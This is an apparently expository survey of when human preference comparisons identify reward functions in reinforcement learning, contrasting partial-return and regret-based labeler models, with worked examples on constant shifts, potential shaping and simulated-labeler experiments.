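Observing the same agent in more than one environment can rule out such mistakes. Cao and colleagues consider maximum-causal-entropy agents whose reward depends only on state and action. They prove that two policies for the same reward determine it up to a constant shift if the environments' discount factors or dynamics differ in a suitable way. This is because an undetected change must be potential shaping in both environments, although the potentials may differ.

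For example, take an agent that can either stay in its room or switch to the other of two rooms, A and B. We observe it once with γ = 0.9 and once with γ = 0.5. Let Φ and Θ be the potentials in these two settings. Shaping changes the reward for staying in A by −0.1Φ(A) in one setting and −0.5Θ(A) in the other. These must be equal, so Θ(A) is one fifth of Φ(A), and the same is true for B. For switching from A to B, we need

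0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) = 0.5Θ(B) − Θ(A) = 0.1Φ(B) − 0.2Φ(A).

This is true only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), in which case shaping adds the same number to every reward. Only a constant shift remains.

The corridor before and after the button swap also provides enough variety. The only potential that works in both versions is zero everywhere, so noisy behavior in both would determine all the rewards. But Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can lead to large errors in the reward if the two settings are very similar.

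If the reward can depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves noisy behavior unchanged under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor and terminal states stay the same. Observing the agent in more such environments would never reveal the potential, but segment comparisons in a single environment would.

An observer can sometimes use a deadline instead of a second environment to identify the reward. On its last step, an agent has no later steps to plan for, so its choices show how the immediate rewards of its actions compare. Its earlier choices also reflect the rewards it expects later. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this difference determines the reward up to a constant shift. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know what reward the agent receives for its final state.

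### Which assumptions the proof needs

People rarely compare a clip with nothing, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on allowing very flexible comparisons. But the proof also works without empty segments. People can instead compare a step x on its own with the same step followed by another step y. The partial returns are R(x) and R(x) + γR(y), so the choice probability determines γR(y). This works for any step that can follow another one. The comparisons need to include segments of different lengths, since equal-length comparisons can miss a constant shift.

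A wrong value of β does little harm if β is the same for all comparisons, because it only rescales the learned rewards. Skalse proves a corresponding result for Boltzmann-rational behavior and shows that a wrong β is the only error in that model that never changes the ranking of policies.

The learner doesn't need to know the discount factor in advance either. A single step involves no discounting, so the original proof works for any γ. Once the rewards are known, comparisons of two-step segments determine γ, unless all the second steps have zero reward. This is the discount factor people use when they judge clips, which may not be the one the agent should use. Behavior in one environment can't determine γ, because Cao and colleagues' result gives rewards that fit the observed policy for any discount factor.

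The shape of the noise matters much more, because the formula turns probabilities into exact reward differences only by assuming that errors become rarer at a particular rate as those differences grow.

Suppose that one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, that β is 1, and that a learner uses the formula without allowing for random answers. People prefer a step with a reward of 5 to an empty clip 94% of the time instead of the 99% the formula predicts, so the learner infers a reward of 2.8. For a step with a reward of 1, it infers 0.9. An agent choosing between one step worth 5 and four steps worth 1 each, without discounting, should take the single step, but under the learned rewards the four steps are worth 3.5 and the single step 2.8.

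Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, does not assume a particular link function, the function that converts a difference in reward into a choice probability. His methods learn a policy directly and don't require the data to identify the reward.

### What a fit recovers when the model is false

With enough data, the learner in the last example could discover its mistake, because no set of rewards would fit the comparisons of both short and long segments. But a standard fitting procedure would still return whichever rewards fit best.

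In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) describe the best fit as the one that minimizes the average mismatch between the true choice probability for each pair of items and the probability that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. With unlimited data, this weighting makes no difference if the model is true, but if it is false, the learned scores depend on which pairs the researchers chose to show.

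*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which this reverses a ranking. Three items, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But if all three pairs appear equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B a higher score than A. If people compare A with B twice as often as either of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first.

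*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) helps explain such reversals by showing that, when people disagree, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their Borda score, the probability of beating a randomly drawn competitor. In Xing's example, A beats a random competitor 60% of the time, while B does so 64% of the time because of its large lead over C.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores. Some set of scores can therefore produce a given set of choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of items. In Xing's example, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A. They add up to 2, so no set of scores fits.

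Xing applied this test to about 15,000 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true. Fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore probably false for these votes, but the error is small, about 0.003 bits per comparison. The result was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

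### Attention and defaults

Passing the test would not prove that the scores are rewards. Xing proposes a more general model in which the log-odds of choosing one item over another are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the true difference in reward. The multiplier β represents how well people notice the difference, and it can vary from one comparison to another. The default η represents everything else that affects the choice, such as the order in which the items appear or a liking for a familiar format.

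If people choose a step over an empty clip 27% of the time, the partial-return model with β = 1 implies that the step's reward is −1. In Xing's model, the reward could also be −10 with β = 0.1, if people rarely notice what is bad about the step, or it could be 0 with a default of −1 against clips in which something happens. A choice probability of 50% is just as ambiguous, because the two items may be almost equally good or there may be a large difference that people fail to see.

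More data of the same kind can't determine which rewards are correct. Xing proves that if defaults can differ freely between pairs, any rewards can fit any choice probabilities. Without defaults but with a separate β for each pair, any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair will fit. Some defaults also pass the cycle test. For example, if people give every item in a familiar format the same bonus, the Bradley–Terry model can fit their choices perfectly, and the learner will treat the bonus as reward.

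This removes much of the advantage that comparisons had over behavior. In their proof, Skalse and colleagues calculate an exact reward from each choice probability, which is possible only if we know how attention and defaults affect that choice. But inferring rewards from behavior requires similar assumptions. A learner that misjudges why an agent makes mistakes will also infer the wrong rewards.

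Researchers can try to separate the explanations by measuring more than choices. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known. The slope relating these differences to the log-odds of a choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants, so the same difference shifted one person's log-odds up to six times as much as another's.

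Response times helped show how large a difference was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time carried about 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with only 0.0001 bits for a single choice. But this was a perceptual task with a correct answer, and it is unclear how well response times would work for judgments about an agent's behavior.

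## Reward changes that preferences miss and policies do not

Unlimited comparisons of segments can determine the reward of every possible transition, but the proof assumes that people make mistakes at a known rate and compare segments of different lengths. Without these conditions, two reward functions can produce identical preferences and opposite optimal policies, and Knox and colleagues constructed several such cases. Preferences still reveal some differences that behavior does not, such as potential shaping, but the reverse is now also true, so neither source is finer than the other.

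### Choices without mistakes

Suppose an agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, or a gamble, which gives a reward of 11 or −10 with equal probability. The episode ends after either action. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent should take it. If the reward for winning were 9 instead of 11, the gamble's expected reward would be −0.5, and the agent should take the safe action.

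Suppose a person compares clips of the three outcomes and always picks the one with the larger partial return. This person ranks winning above playing safe, and playing safe above losing. The ranking is the same whether the reward for winning is 11, 9 or any other positive amount, so we can't learn from even unlimited comparisons whether to gamble. We could learn it by watching an optimal agent make this choice once.

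Knox and colleagues relate this to the distinction between ordinal and cardinal utility. A ranking of outcomes gives an ordinal utility function, which represents only their order. Decisions about risk require a cardinal utility function, which also represents how much better one outcome is than another.

Mistakes can supply the missing information. Under the partial-return model with β = 1, a person picks the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if the reward for winning is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. With β = 0.1, the person is less reliable and makes this mistake 25% and 29% of the time, respectively, so it takes far fewer comparisons to tell the two rewards apart.

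This works only if the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the difference. Someone who answers at random a tenth of the time, and correctly otherwise, picks the clip with the higher reward 95% of the time, whether its reward is 11 or 9.

The problem can also arise in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent can leave a building through an exit with a reward of −10, or by a detour of two steps with a reward of −4 each. The detour is better because its total reward is −8. If each of its steps had a reward of −6, the total would be −12, and the agent should use the exit. But a person who compares one-step clips without mistakes prefers a step of the detour to the exit in both cases.

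Longer clips don't necessarily help. Knox and colleagues show how to build such an example for any fixed clip length by making the detour one step longer than the clips. With two-step clips, the detour could have three steps, each with a reward of −3 in one case and −3.5 in the other. Two of these steps total −6 or −7, both better than the exit, but the full detour totals −9 or −10.5. To tell the two cases apart, the person would have to compare the exit with the full detour, which doesn't fit into a clip.

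### What rankings and lotteries determine

If people can compare segments of any length, their rankings contain more information. The amount of extra information depends on the environment, and Skalse and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on it.

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes a ranking in any environment, and neither does changing the reward of an impossible transition.

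Leaving impossible transitions aside, a reward change that preserves segment preferences must at least preserve the order of single-step rewards, because people can compare those steps directly. It must also keep zero rewards at zero, because people can compare a step with an empty segment. Skalse and colleagues call changes that meet both conditions zero-preserving monotonic transformations. Raising the prize from 9 to 11 is one example.

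They give an example environment at each limit. In one, an agent can press two buttons as often as it likes, for rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Pressing the first button twice gives a partial return of 1 + γ, the same as pressing the second button once. A person who never makes mistakes is indifferent between these segments, and would stop being indifferent if the ratio between the two rewards changed at all, so their preferences determine the rewards except for their scale.

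In the other environment, the agent receives a positive reward on its first step and zero afterward. Any positive value for that first reward fits the person's choices. The same limit applies to the gamble, because the episode ends after one bet and no segment contains two outcomes whose rewards could be added.

If the agent could bet repeatedly, a person could compare a clip of one win and one loss with a clip of two safe steps. Without discounting, the first clip has a partial return of 1 if winning pays 11 and −1 if it pays 9, so the person's choice shows whether the gamble is worth taking. Comparing longer clips can measure the prize more precisely. For example, a clip with 10 wins and 11 losses is exactly as good as playing safe if winning pays 11.

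Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use this idea to explain why choices without mistakes can be enough. In a long trajectory, the share of time spent in each state can serve as a probability. Their argument concerns preferences in the limit of no discounting and requires people to judge clips that may be very long.

Another solution is to ask about the gamble itself, which is a lottery (a probability distribution over runs). A person who maximizes expected return would accept a coin flip between 11 and −10 but not one between 9 and −10. We could also vary the odds until the person is indifferent between gambling and playing safe, which happens at a 48% chance of winning if the prize is 11 and at 53% if it is 9.

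Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between lotteries over full runs determine the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and changes to transitions the agent can never reach. None of these changes affects what the agent should do in a state it can reach.

Rankings of individual full runs miss the same three kinds of change. Skalse and colleagues note that these rankings can also miss others, and they leave the exact set as an open question. The change from 11 to 9 is one of these others, since every run of the gamble consists of a single outcome.

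### Constant shifts

Adding the same constant to every reward does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, whether or not people make mistakes.

In the four-cell corridor, adding 2 to the reward for each step changes it from −1 to +1. The agent should then never enter the goal, because with γ = 0.9 it gets a return of 10 by wandering forever and only 2.71 by walking straight to the goal from cell 3. But the shift adds the same 5.42 to the discounted sum of any three steps taken before the episode ends, so a person comparing such three-step clips chooses between them with the same probabilities as before.

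Even a shift that doesn't change the sign of any reward can change the optimal policy. In the building with a detour, suppose that each of the two detour steps has a reward of −4 and the exit has a reward of −10. Subtracting 3 from every reward changes the detour's total from −8 to −14 and the exit's from −10 to −13, so taking the exit becomes optimal. The reward for a detour step is still 6 higher than the reward for the exit, so the preference probabilities for one-step comparisons don't change.

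A constant shift in reward does not change which policies are optimal if every run from a given state has the same length, because it adds the same amount to each run. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force tasks to run for a fixed number of steps, as Christiano and colleagues did.

Other common practices choose the constant indirectly. Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned rewards, and later researchers limited the range of the reward network's output or penalized large weights. Knox and colleagues object that these papers don't discuss what these choices assume about people's goals. For example, normalizing the corridor's rewards to average zero would make every step worth zero, so any behavior would be optimal.

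### A derivation for equal-length comparisons

Skalse and colleagues name limits on segment length as a topic for future work. When noisy comparisons use only segments of n steps, a short derivation shows exactly what remains unknown about the reward.

In the Bradley–Terry model, choices determine the items' scores up to an added constant, provided that the comparisons link all the items together. *ResponseRank* (2025) summarizes this classical result. Here the items are segments and their scores are partial returns. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes adding a constant as the only source of invariance in ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning. The derivation determines whether this is also true of single-step rewards.

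Suppose two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, both fit the choice probabilities for all pairs of n-step segments, with β and γ known. Let D(x) = R₂(x) − R₁(x) be the difference between the rewards they give to transition x. By the classical fact, the discounted sum of D over every n-step segment is the same number, k.

Now take a path of n + 1 transitions, x₁ to xₙ₊₁. It contains two overlapping n-step segments, one that leaves out the last transition and one that leaves out the first. Let S be the discounted sum of D over the transitions they share, counted from x₂. Then

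D(x₁) + γS = k, and S + γⁿ⁻¹D(xₙ₊₁) = k.

Multiplying the second equation by γ and subtracting it from the first eliminates S:

D(x₁) − γⁿD(xₙ₊₁) = (1 − γ)k.

If γ is below 1, one constant solution is c = (1 − γ)k / (1 − γⁿ). To see whether there are others, we can measure how far D is from c:

D(xₙ₊₁) − c = [D(x₁) − c] / γⁿ.

Any deviation from c must therefore grow by a factor of 1/γⁿ every n steps. With γ = 0.9 and two-step segments, a deviation of 1 would become about 38,000 after 100 steps and keep growing as long as the path continued. This is impossible if every path can continue forever, because a finite environment has only finitely many rewards. The deviation must then be zero, so R₂ is R₁ plus a constant.

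If no run ever ends, adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential. Comparisons between segments of equal length then still distinguish more reward functions than optimal policies do, because they determine everything about the reward except this constant and the rewards of impossible transitions.

The corridor is different because its runs can end. Suppose that all clips stop at or before the goal. The agent can wander forever after any step that doesn't enter the goal, so D must equal c for these steps. It can also wander for n steps before entering the goal, so the equation gives D = c for the final step too. Again, only a constant shift leaves preferences unchanged, but here it can change the optimal policy. The shift is no longer potential shaping, because the constant potential would also have to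 apply at the goal.

### Checkerboards

Without discounting (γ = 1), the equation reduces to D(x₁) = D(xₙ₊₁), so D must repeat every n steps along a path, but it doesn't have to be constant.

An agent on a checkerboard grid must move to a neighboring square at every step. The potential is 1 on black squares and 0 on white squares, so shaping adds 1 to every move onto a black square and subtracts 1 from every move onto a white square. These changes cancel over any segment with an even number of steps, because it starts and ends on the same color. Comparisons of even-length segments therefore cannot reveal them. Comparisons of three-step segments can, because a segment that starts on white gains 1 and one that starts on black loses 1.

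This is usually harmless, because potential shaping preserves optimal policies. It can change the optimal policy when the grid has one exit on a white square and another on a black square. In proper potential shaping, the potential at both exits should be zero, but here it is 1 at the black exit. For an agent that starts on white, the change adds 0 to every run that ends at the white exit and 1 to every run that ends at the black exit. If the white exit was originally better by 0.5, the black exit becomes better by 0.5. Comparisons of even-length clips that stop at the exits would not reveal this reversal.

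The checkerboard pattern disappears if the agent can stand still somewhere. A clip of n waiting steps must have a total difference of k, so each waiting step has a difference of k/n. If the agent can reach the waiting place after some other step, it can stay there until a waiting step falls a multiple of n steps after that other step. The two steps must then have the same difference, k/n. In the corridor, the agent can stand still by bumping into the wall, so only a constant shift is invisible there, even without discounting.

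With γ slightly below 1, the checkerboard potential is detectable in theory but hard to detect in practice. At γ = 0.99, it lowers the partial return of a two-step clip by about 0.02 if the clip starts on black and doesn't change it if the clip starts on white. At β = 1, this could change a choice probability from 50% to 50.5%. Measuring such a small difference reliably would take tens of thousands of comparisons.

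### How to determine the constant

Comparing segments of different lengths can reveal a constant shift, because the shift changes the longer segment's return more. For example, a person might compare a one-step segment with a two-step segment, neither of which reaches the goal. With γ = 1 and β = 1, a person who follows the partial-return model chooses the one-step segment 73% of the time if each step is worth −1, but 27% of the time if each step is worth +1.

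Clips of equal length can also reveal the shift if some of them continue after the episode ends. Suppose a person compares a clip of two ordinary steps with one in which the agent enters the goal and then stays there for one step. If the learner knows that staying at the goal has zero reward, the second clip contains only one step whose reward can shift, so the choice probabilities are again 73% and 27%.

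The derivation explains why this is sufficient when γ is below 1. A path that enters the goal can now continue forever, so D must equal c for every transition, including those after the end. Both reward functions give zero reward after the end, so D is zero there, and c must be zero too.

Knox and colleagues proposed this method and found that partial-return learning did much worse without such clips. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) gives the same explanation for poor results on some of its datasets.

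But Knox and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes, without support from the preferences, that people treat the time after an episode as worth zero. People might instead think, for example, that a robot that has finished its task is free to do something else useful.

Assuming the wrong reward for steps after the goal can bring back the original problem. Suppose people dislike clips in which a robot stands idle and judge each step after the goal as if it were worth −2. A learner that fixes these steps at zero can fit all equal-length comparisons only by adding 2 to every other reward. This raises the learned reward for each step in the corridor from −1 to +1, so an agent trained on it will avoid the goal.

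### One-step clips and the discount factor

If people compare only one-step clips, which involve no discounting, their choices contain no information about the discount factor γ, even though γ can determine which policy is optimal.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now and stop, or wait, receiving nothing now and 6 one step later. Waiting is worth 5.4 at γ = 0.9 and 4.8 at γ = 0.8, so the agent should wait only in the first case. The one-step clips have partial returns of 5, 0 and 6 in both cases.

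Preferences between two-step clips would reveal whether γ is 0.9 or 0.8. One clip could show the agent waiting and then receiving a reward of 6, and the other could show it taking a reward of 5 and then staying in the terminal state. At β = 1, a person prefers the first clip 60% of the time if γ is 0.9, and 45% if it is 0.8.

We can learn even less about the reward from preferences between one-step clips if both clips in each pair start in the same state, because each preference then depends only on how rewards within that state compare. Adding 100 to the reward for every step that starts in cell 3 of the corridor would leave these preferences unchanged, but the agent's best plan would then be to stay in cell 3 by bumping into the wall forever.

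### Two definitions of "identifiable"

Knox and colleagues conclude that the partial-return model is not identifiable in general, while Skalse and colleagues prove that it determines the reward of every possible transition. Both results are correct because they address different questions.

| | Knox and colleagues | Skalse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Segments compared | All pairs of one fixed length, and the result must hold for every such length | All pairs of any lengths, including empty segments |
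| Mistakes | Depends on the result, and the gamble assumes none | Bradley–Terry noise for the main result, with separate results for choices without mistakes |
| Discount factor | Unknown | Known and below 1 |
| What the data should determine | The set of optimal policies | The reward function, as far as possible |

Knox and colleagues ask for less information than Skalse and colleagues do, but they also allow less data. Each of their counterexamples removes something that Skalse and colleagues' proof uses: informative mistakes, segments of different lengths, or a known discount factor.

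Skalse and colleagues also define the reward in terminal states as zero. Knox and colleagues point out that their own paper uses the same assumption to rule out constant shifts. They write that Skalse and colleagues changed the learning problem to preferences between distributions over trajectories. That is true of the result on lotteries, but the theorem on noisy comparisons uses ordinary pairs of segments.

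The papers agree about noiseless comparisons of segments. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of the data sources they study are enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but that noiseless segment comparisons are an exception.

In practice, a constant shift is the most serious of the three problems. Researchers usually choose the discount factor themselves, so they don't need to infer it from preferences. Nobody makes perfectly consistent choices, although a finite dataset can look as if someone did. If people compared the winning clip with the safe clip 3,000 times at β = 1, they would probably make no mistakes, whether the reward for winning was 11 or 9. More comparisons would eventually reveal the difference. But no number of comparisons between equal-length clips can reveal a constant shift if every clip stops by the end of the episode, and many tasks end when the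 agent succeeds or fails.

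## Preferences based on regret, and tests with simulated labelers

A person may dislike a segment in which an agent walks away from its goal, even if it contains as much reward as one in which the agent walks toward the goal. Knox and colleagues therefore proposed a model in which people compare segments by regret, the return the agent loses by choosing suboptimal actions. Preferences that follow this model determine less about the reward than preferences based on partial return, but they always determine which policies are optimal. If people judge segments by regret, that could also explain why fitting the partial-return model to their answers often works.

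### The regret model

If every action has only one possible outcome, the regret of an n-step segment from s₀ to sₙ is

V\*(s₀) − [G(σ) + γⁿV\*(sₙ)].

The first term is the best return available from the start of the segment. The bracketed expression is the return of an agent that follows the segment and then acts optimally. Under the regret model, the log-odds of preferring σ₁ to σ₂ are β × (regret of σ₂ − regret of σ₁).

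The partial-return and regret models make different predictions about two clips from the four-cell corridor, with γ = 1 and β = 1. In the first, the agent walks from cell 3 to cell 1. In the second, it starts in cell 2, moves left to cell 3 and bumps into the wall. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts a 50% chance of choosing either. The first clip has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0, and the second has a regret of −2 − (−2 − 3) = 3. The regret model therefore predicts that people choose the walk toward the goal 95% of the time.

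Knox and colleagues also give the example of a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car speeds toward the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape is the only penalized event in either clip. The second has the lower regret, because the driver did as well as possible from a bad starting position.

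When outcomes depend on chance, the regret given by the formula above partly reflects luck. In the earlier choice between a safe reward of 0 and a gamble that yields 11 or −10, gambling is optimal. But the formula gives a regret of 10.5 to a clip in which the agent gambles and loses, and only 0.5 to a clip in which it takes the safe reward.

Knox and colleagues correct for this by removing the effect of luck from every step. What remains is

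regret(σ) = the discounted sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps of σ.

Each term is the optimal advantage with its sign reversed. Regret in this form is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. Both outcomes of the gamble now have zero regret, while playing safe still has a regret of 0.5.

The corrected model implies that a person is indifferent between a clip of winning the gamble and a clip of losing it. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. They suggest that the uncorrected formula may fit better when people judge outcomes.

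When transitions are deterministic, the two models agree about segments that start in the same state and end in terminal states, because the starting values cancel and the final values are zero.

### What regret-based preferences leave open

Potential shaping lowers Q\*(s, a) and V\*(s) by the same amount, Φ(s), so their difference stays the same. Successor redistribution doesn't change any Q-value. Therefore, neither change can affect a preference based on regret.

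The five-cell corridor provides an example. The agent walks from cell 4 to cell 2 in segment A and from cell 2 to cell 4 in segment B, with γ = 1 and β = 1. The original reward and its two shaped versions led to completely different choices under the partial-return model, but they lead to the same choices under the regret model:

| | Original reward | Φ = −distance | Φ = +distance |
|---|---|---|---|
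| V\* in cell 4 | −4 | 0 | −8 |
| V\* in cell 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Regret of A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of preferring A, partial-return model | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Probability of preferring A, regret model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

No other reward changes preserve the optimal advantage. From the definitions of Q\* and V\*, the expected reward of an action is

A\*(s, a) + V\*(s) − γ × (expected value of V\*(s′)).

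If two reward functions have the same optimal advantages, their expected rewards can differ only because their state values differ. This difference is potential shaping, with Φ equal to the first function's V\* minus the second's. Any remaining difference doesn't change expected rewards, so it is successor redistribution.

These are also the two changes that can't be detected from Boltzmann-rational behavior. Skalse and colleagues define a Boltzmann-rational policy in terms of the optimal advantage, so anyone who knows β can calculate the advantages from the action frequencies and the action frequencies from the advantages.

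Unlimited regret-based comparisons determine the optimal advantages too, if people make mistakes at the rate the model assumes and β is known. To find A\* for an action, we can compare a clip with zero regret to one where the agent takes the action and then acts optimally. The log-odds of preferring the zero-regret clip equal β times the regret of that single action. Regret-based comparisons therefore give exactly as much information about the reward as Boltzmann-rational behavior does. They give less than partial-return comparisons of segments of all lengths, which determine the reward of every possible transition.

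Regret-based preferences also require more of the labeler, the person who compares the clips. To judge partial return, the labeler only has to evaluate what happens in a clip, but judging regret also requires knowing how the agent could have done better. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less realistic in domains where people have little expertise.

### Why these preferences identify optimal policies

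Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based preferences identify the set of optimal policies even if all clips have the same length and the discount factor is unknown. The proof assumes only that people choose the clip with lower regret more than half the time, and choose each clip equally often when the two have equal regret. This assumption also holds for people who never make mistakes.

With unlimited data, a reward function and discount factor that fit perfectly must rank all segments by regret in the same order as the true ones. The segments at the top of this ranking have zero regret, because regret can't be negative and an agent can always act optimally. An action is optimal in a state exactly when one of these top segments includes that action in that state. The ranking therefore determines the optimal actions in every state, and so the set of optimal policies.

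The same argument fails for partial return because the segments with the most reward may contain suboptimal actions. For example, an agent might collect a large reward just before a disaster.

The theorem covers the cases where partial-return preferences failed. If winning the gamble gives a reward of 11, a person who compares clips by regret without mistakes prefers both outcomes of gambling to playing safe. If winning gives 9, the same person prefers playing safe to both. In the building with an exit and a two-step detour, one-step clips are enough with regret. When the exit's reward is −10 and each detour step's is −4, the first detour step has no regret and the exit has a regret of 2. When each detour step's reward is −6, these regrets are reversed. A constant shift that changes the optimal policy also changes which clips have zero regret, so comparisons reveal it.

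Knox and colleagues point out that demonstrations provide less information than regret-based comparisons. If we assume that a demonstration is optimal, we know that no other segment is better, but we don't know which others are equally good, so some optimal actions may remain unknown. Regret-based comparisons show which segments are equally good.

Fitting the regret model is computationally difficult because the learner needs the optimal values under each reward function it tries, and these change whenever it adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the whole task again at each adjustment by preparing a collection of policies in advance. For each policy, they calculated how much of each rewarded feature, such as coins or roadblocks, it would encounter. The policy's value under any new reward is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the best policy in the collection gives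 an estimate of the optimal value. They removed every policy that was optimal under the true reward so that the collection would not already contain the solution.

### Comparing the models with simulated labelers

The theorem assumes unlimited data. To compare the models on small datasets, Knox and colleagues generated 100 grid worlds in which an agent receives a negative reward for every move and may encounter coins, roadblocks and cells that end the episode in success or failure. A program labeled pairs of clips using the true reward, which was hidden from the learner. Each clip had a random starting cell and three random actions.

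Each model learned from preferences it had generated itself, and both used the same pairs of clips. The researchers then computed an optimal policy for each learned reward and tested that policy under the true reward. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal.

| Number of preferences | Grids with near-optimal results, regret model | Grids with near-optimal results, partial-return model |
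|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

The regret model did better than the partial-return model at every dataset size, whether or not the simulated labelers made mistakes. The difference in returns was statistically significant in 12 of 14 comparisons. The data included clips that continued after the end of an episode. Unlike the partial-return model, the regret model did about as well without those clips.

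Knox and colleagues varied the clip length from 1 to 20 steps in 30 grids. The partial-return model improved as clips became longer, and at 20 steps it performed about as well as the regret model when there were no labeling mistakes. A longer clip shows more of an action's consequences, so its partial return is a better guide to whether the action was good.

The gap could be much larger when outcomes depended on chance. The same researchers built small grids with a safe exit worth 50 and risky exits that paid one of two amounts with equal probability. They tested ten grids for each of four pairs of amounts. The regret model was near-optimal in every grid. The partial-return model failed in all ten grids when the risky exits paid 1,000 or −50, even though they averaged 475. Labeling mistakes didn't help there, probably because a simulated labeler with β = 1 almost never makes a mistake when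 rewards differ by hundreds. When the amounts were 100 and −1,000, the partial-return model failed in every grid without labeling mistakes and succeeded in every grid with them. It also succeeded with the other two pairs of amounts.

In all these tests, each model learned from labelers who followed it exactly. Knox and colleagues also trained each model on preferences generated by the other. Both models did worse on the other's preferences than on their own, but the partial-return model did better with regret-based preferences than the regret model did with partial-return preferences. The regret model may therefore be more sensitive to labelers who don't follow it.

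### Fitting the partial-return model to regret-based preferences

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines the first of these mismatches. A standard learner assigns a number to every transition so that the sums of these numbers explain people's choices. If people actually choose based on sums of optimal advantages, the best-fitting numbers are the optimal advantages, and researchers who assume the partial-return model will treat them as rewards.

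In the four-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the fitted numbers equal the true reward shaped with the potential V\*:

| Step | True reward | + γV\*(s′) | − V\*(s) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 to cell 2 | −1 | −1.71 | +2.71 | 0 |
| Cell 2 to cell 1 | −1 | −0.90 | +1.90 | 0 |
| Cell 1 to goal | −1 | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Bump in cell 3 | −1 | −2.44 | +2.71 | −0.73 |
| Cell 2 to cell 3 | −1 | −2.44 | +1.90 | −1.54 |
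| Cell 1 to cell 2 | −1 | −1.71 | +1.00 | −1.71 |

If an action can have several outcomes, the optimal advantage is the average of this shaped reward over those outcomes. The fitted reward then differs from the true reward by both potential shaping and successor redistribution.

An agent trained with the exact optimal advantages as its reward still learns an optimal policy for the true reward. The largest fitted reward in every state is zero, so no policy can have a return above zero. A policy gets a return of zero from every state only if it always takes actions with zero advantage, which are the optimal actions under the true reward.

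The agent's discount factor no longer matters, because the fitted rewards already account for the future. In the earlier choice between a reward of 5 now and 6 one step later, the optimal advantage for a person with a discount factor of 0.9 is −0.4 for taking the 5 and zero for waiting. An agent trained with these advantages as rewards will wait even if its own discount factor is 0.5. If it were trained on the true rewards with that discount factor, it would take the 5, because waiting would be worth 3.

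Like other shaped rewards, the fitted rewards can fail if the environment changes. If someone swaps the corridor's two buttons, pressing "right" is still optimal under the fitted reward, but it now makes the agent walk into the wall and stay there.

### Errors in the fit

If the fitted advantages exactly match the optimal ones, the agent doesn't need reinforcement learning. It can act greedily by taking the action with the largest fitted advantage in each state. Greedy action and reinforcement learning can lead to different behavior when the fit is imperfect.

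Equal-length comparisons can't determine a constant added to every step, which is one source of error. Adding a constant c to every optimal advantage has the same effect on optimal policies as adding c to every true reward, since optimal advantages and true rewards differ only by shaping. In the corridor, an agent trained with the shifted advantages as its reward avoids the goal if c is greater than 1. Greedy actions stay the same, because c doesn't change which action has the largest advantage in a state.

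*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* reports a test of this problem in 30 grid worlds, with three-step clips and simulated labelers who followed the regret model. Policies optimized for the fitted reward did poorly when no clip continued past the end of an episode, and much better when some clips did. Acting greedily on the fitted numbers was largely unaffected by this change. (The captions of the two figures that show these results attribute the improvement to greedy action, but the running text and appendix contradict them.) Including clips that continued past the end of an episode also moved the largest fitted number in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

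A learner could make these maxima zero by subtracting the largest fitted number in each state from all the numbers in that state. In 90 small grid worlds, this removed any difference between acting greedily and optimizing the fitted reward. But the researchers advise against the subtraction because it is harmful if people actually judge partial return. In the corridor, a correct fit to partial-return preferences gives every step a reward of −1. The subtraction would change all these rewards to zero, making any behavior optimal.

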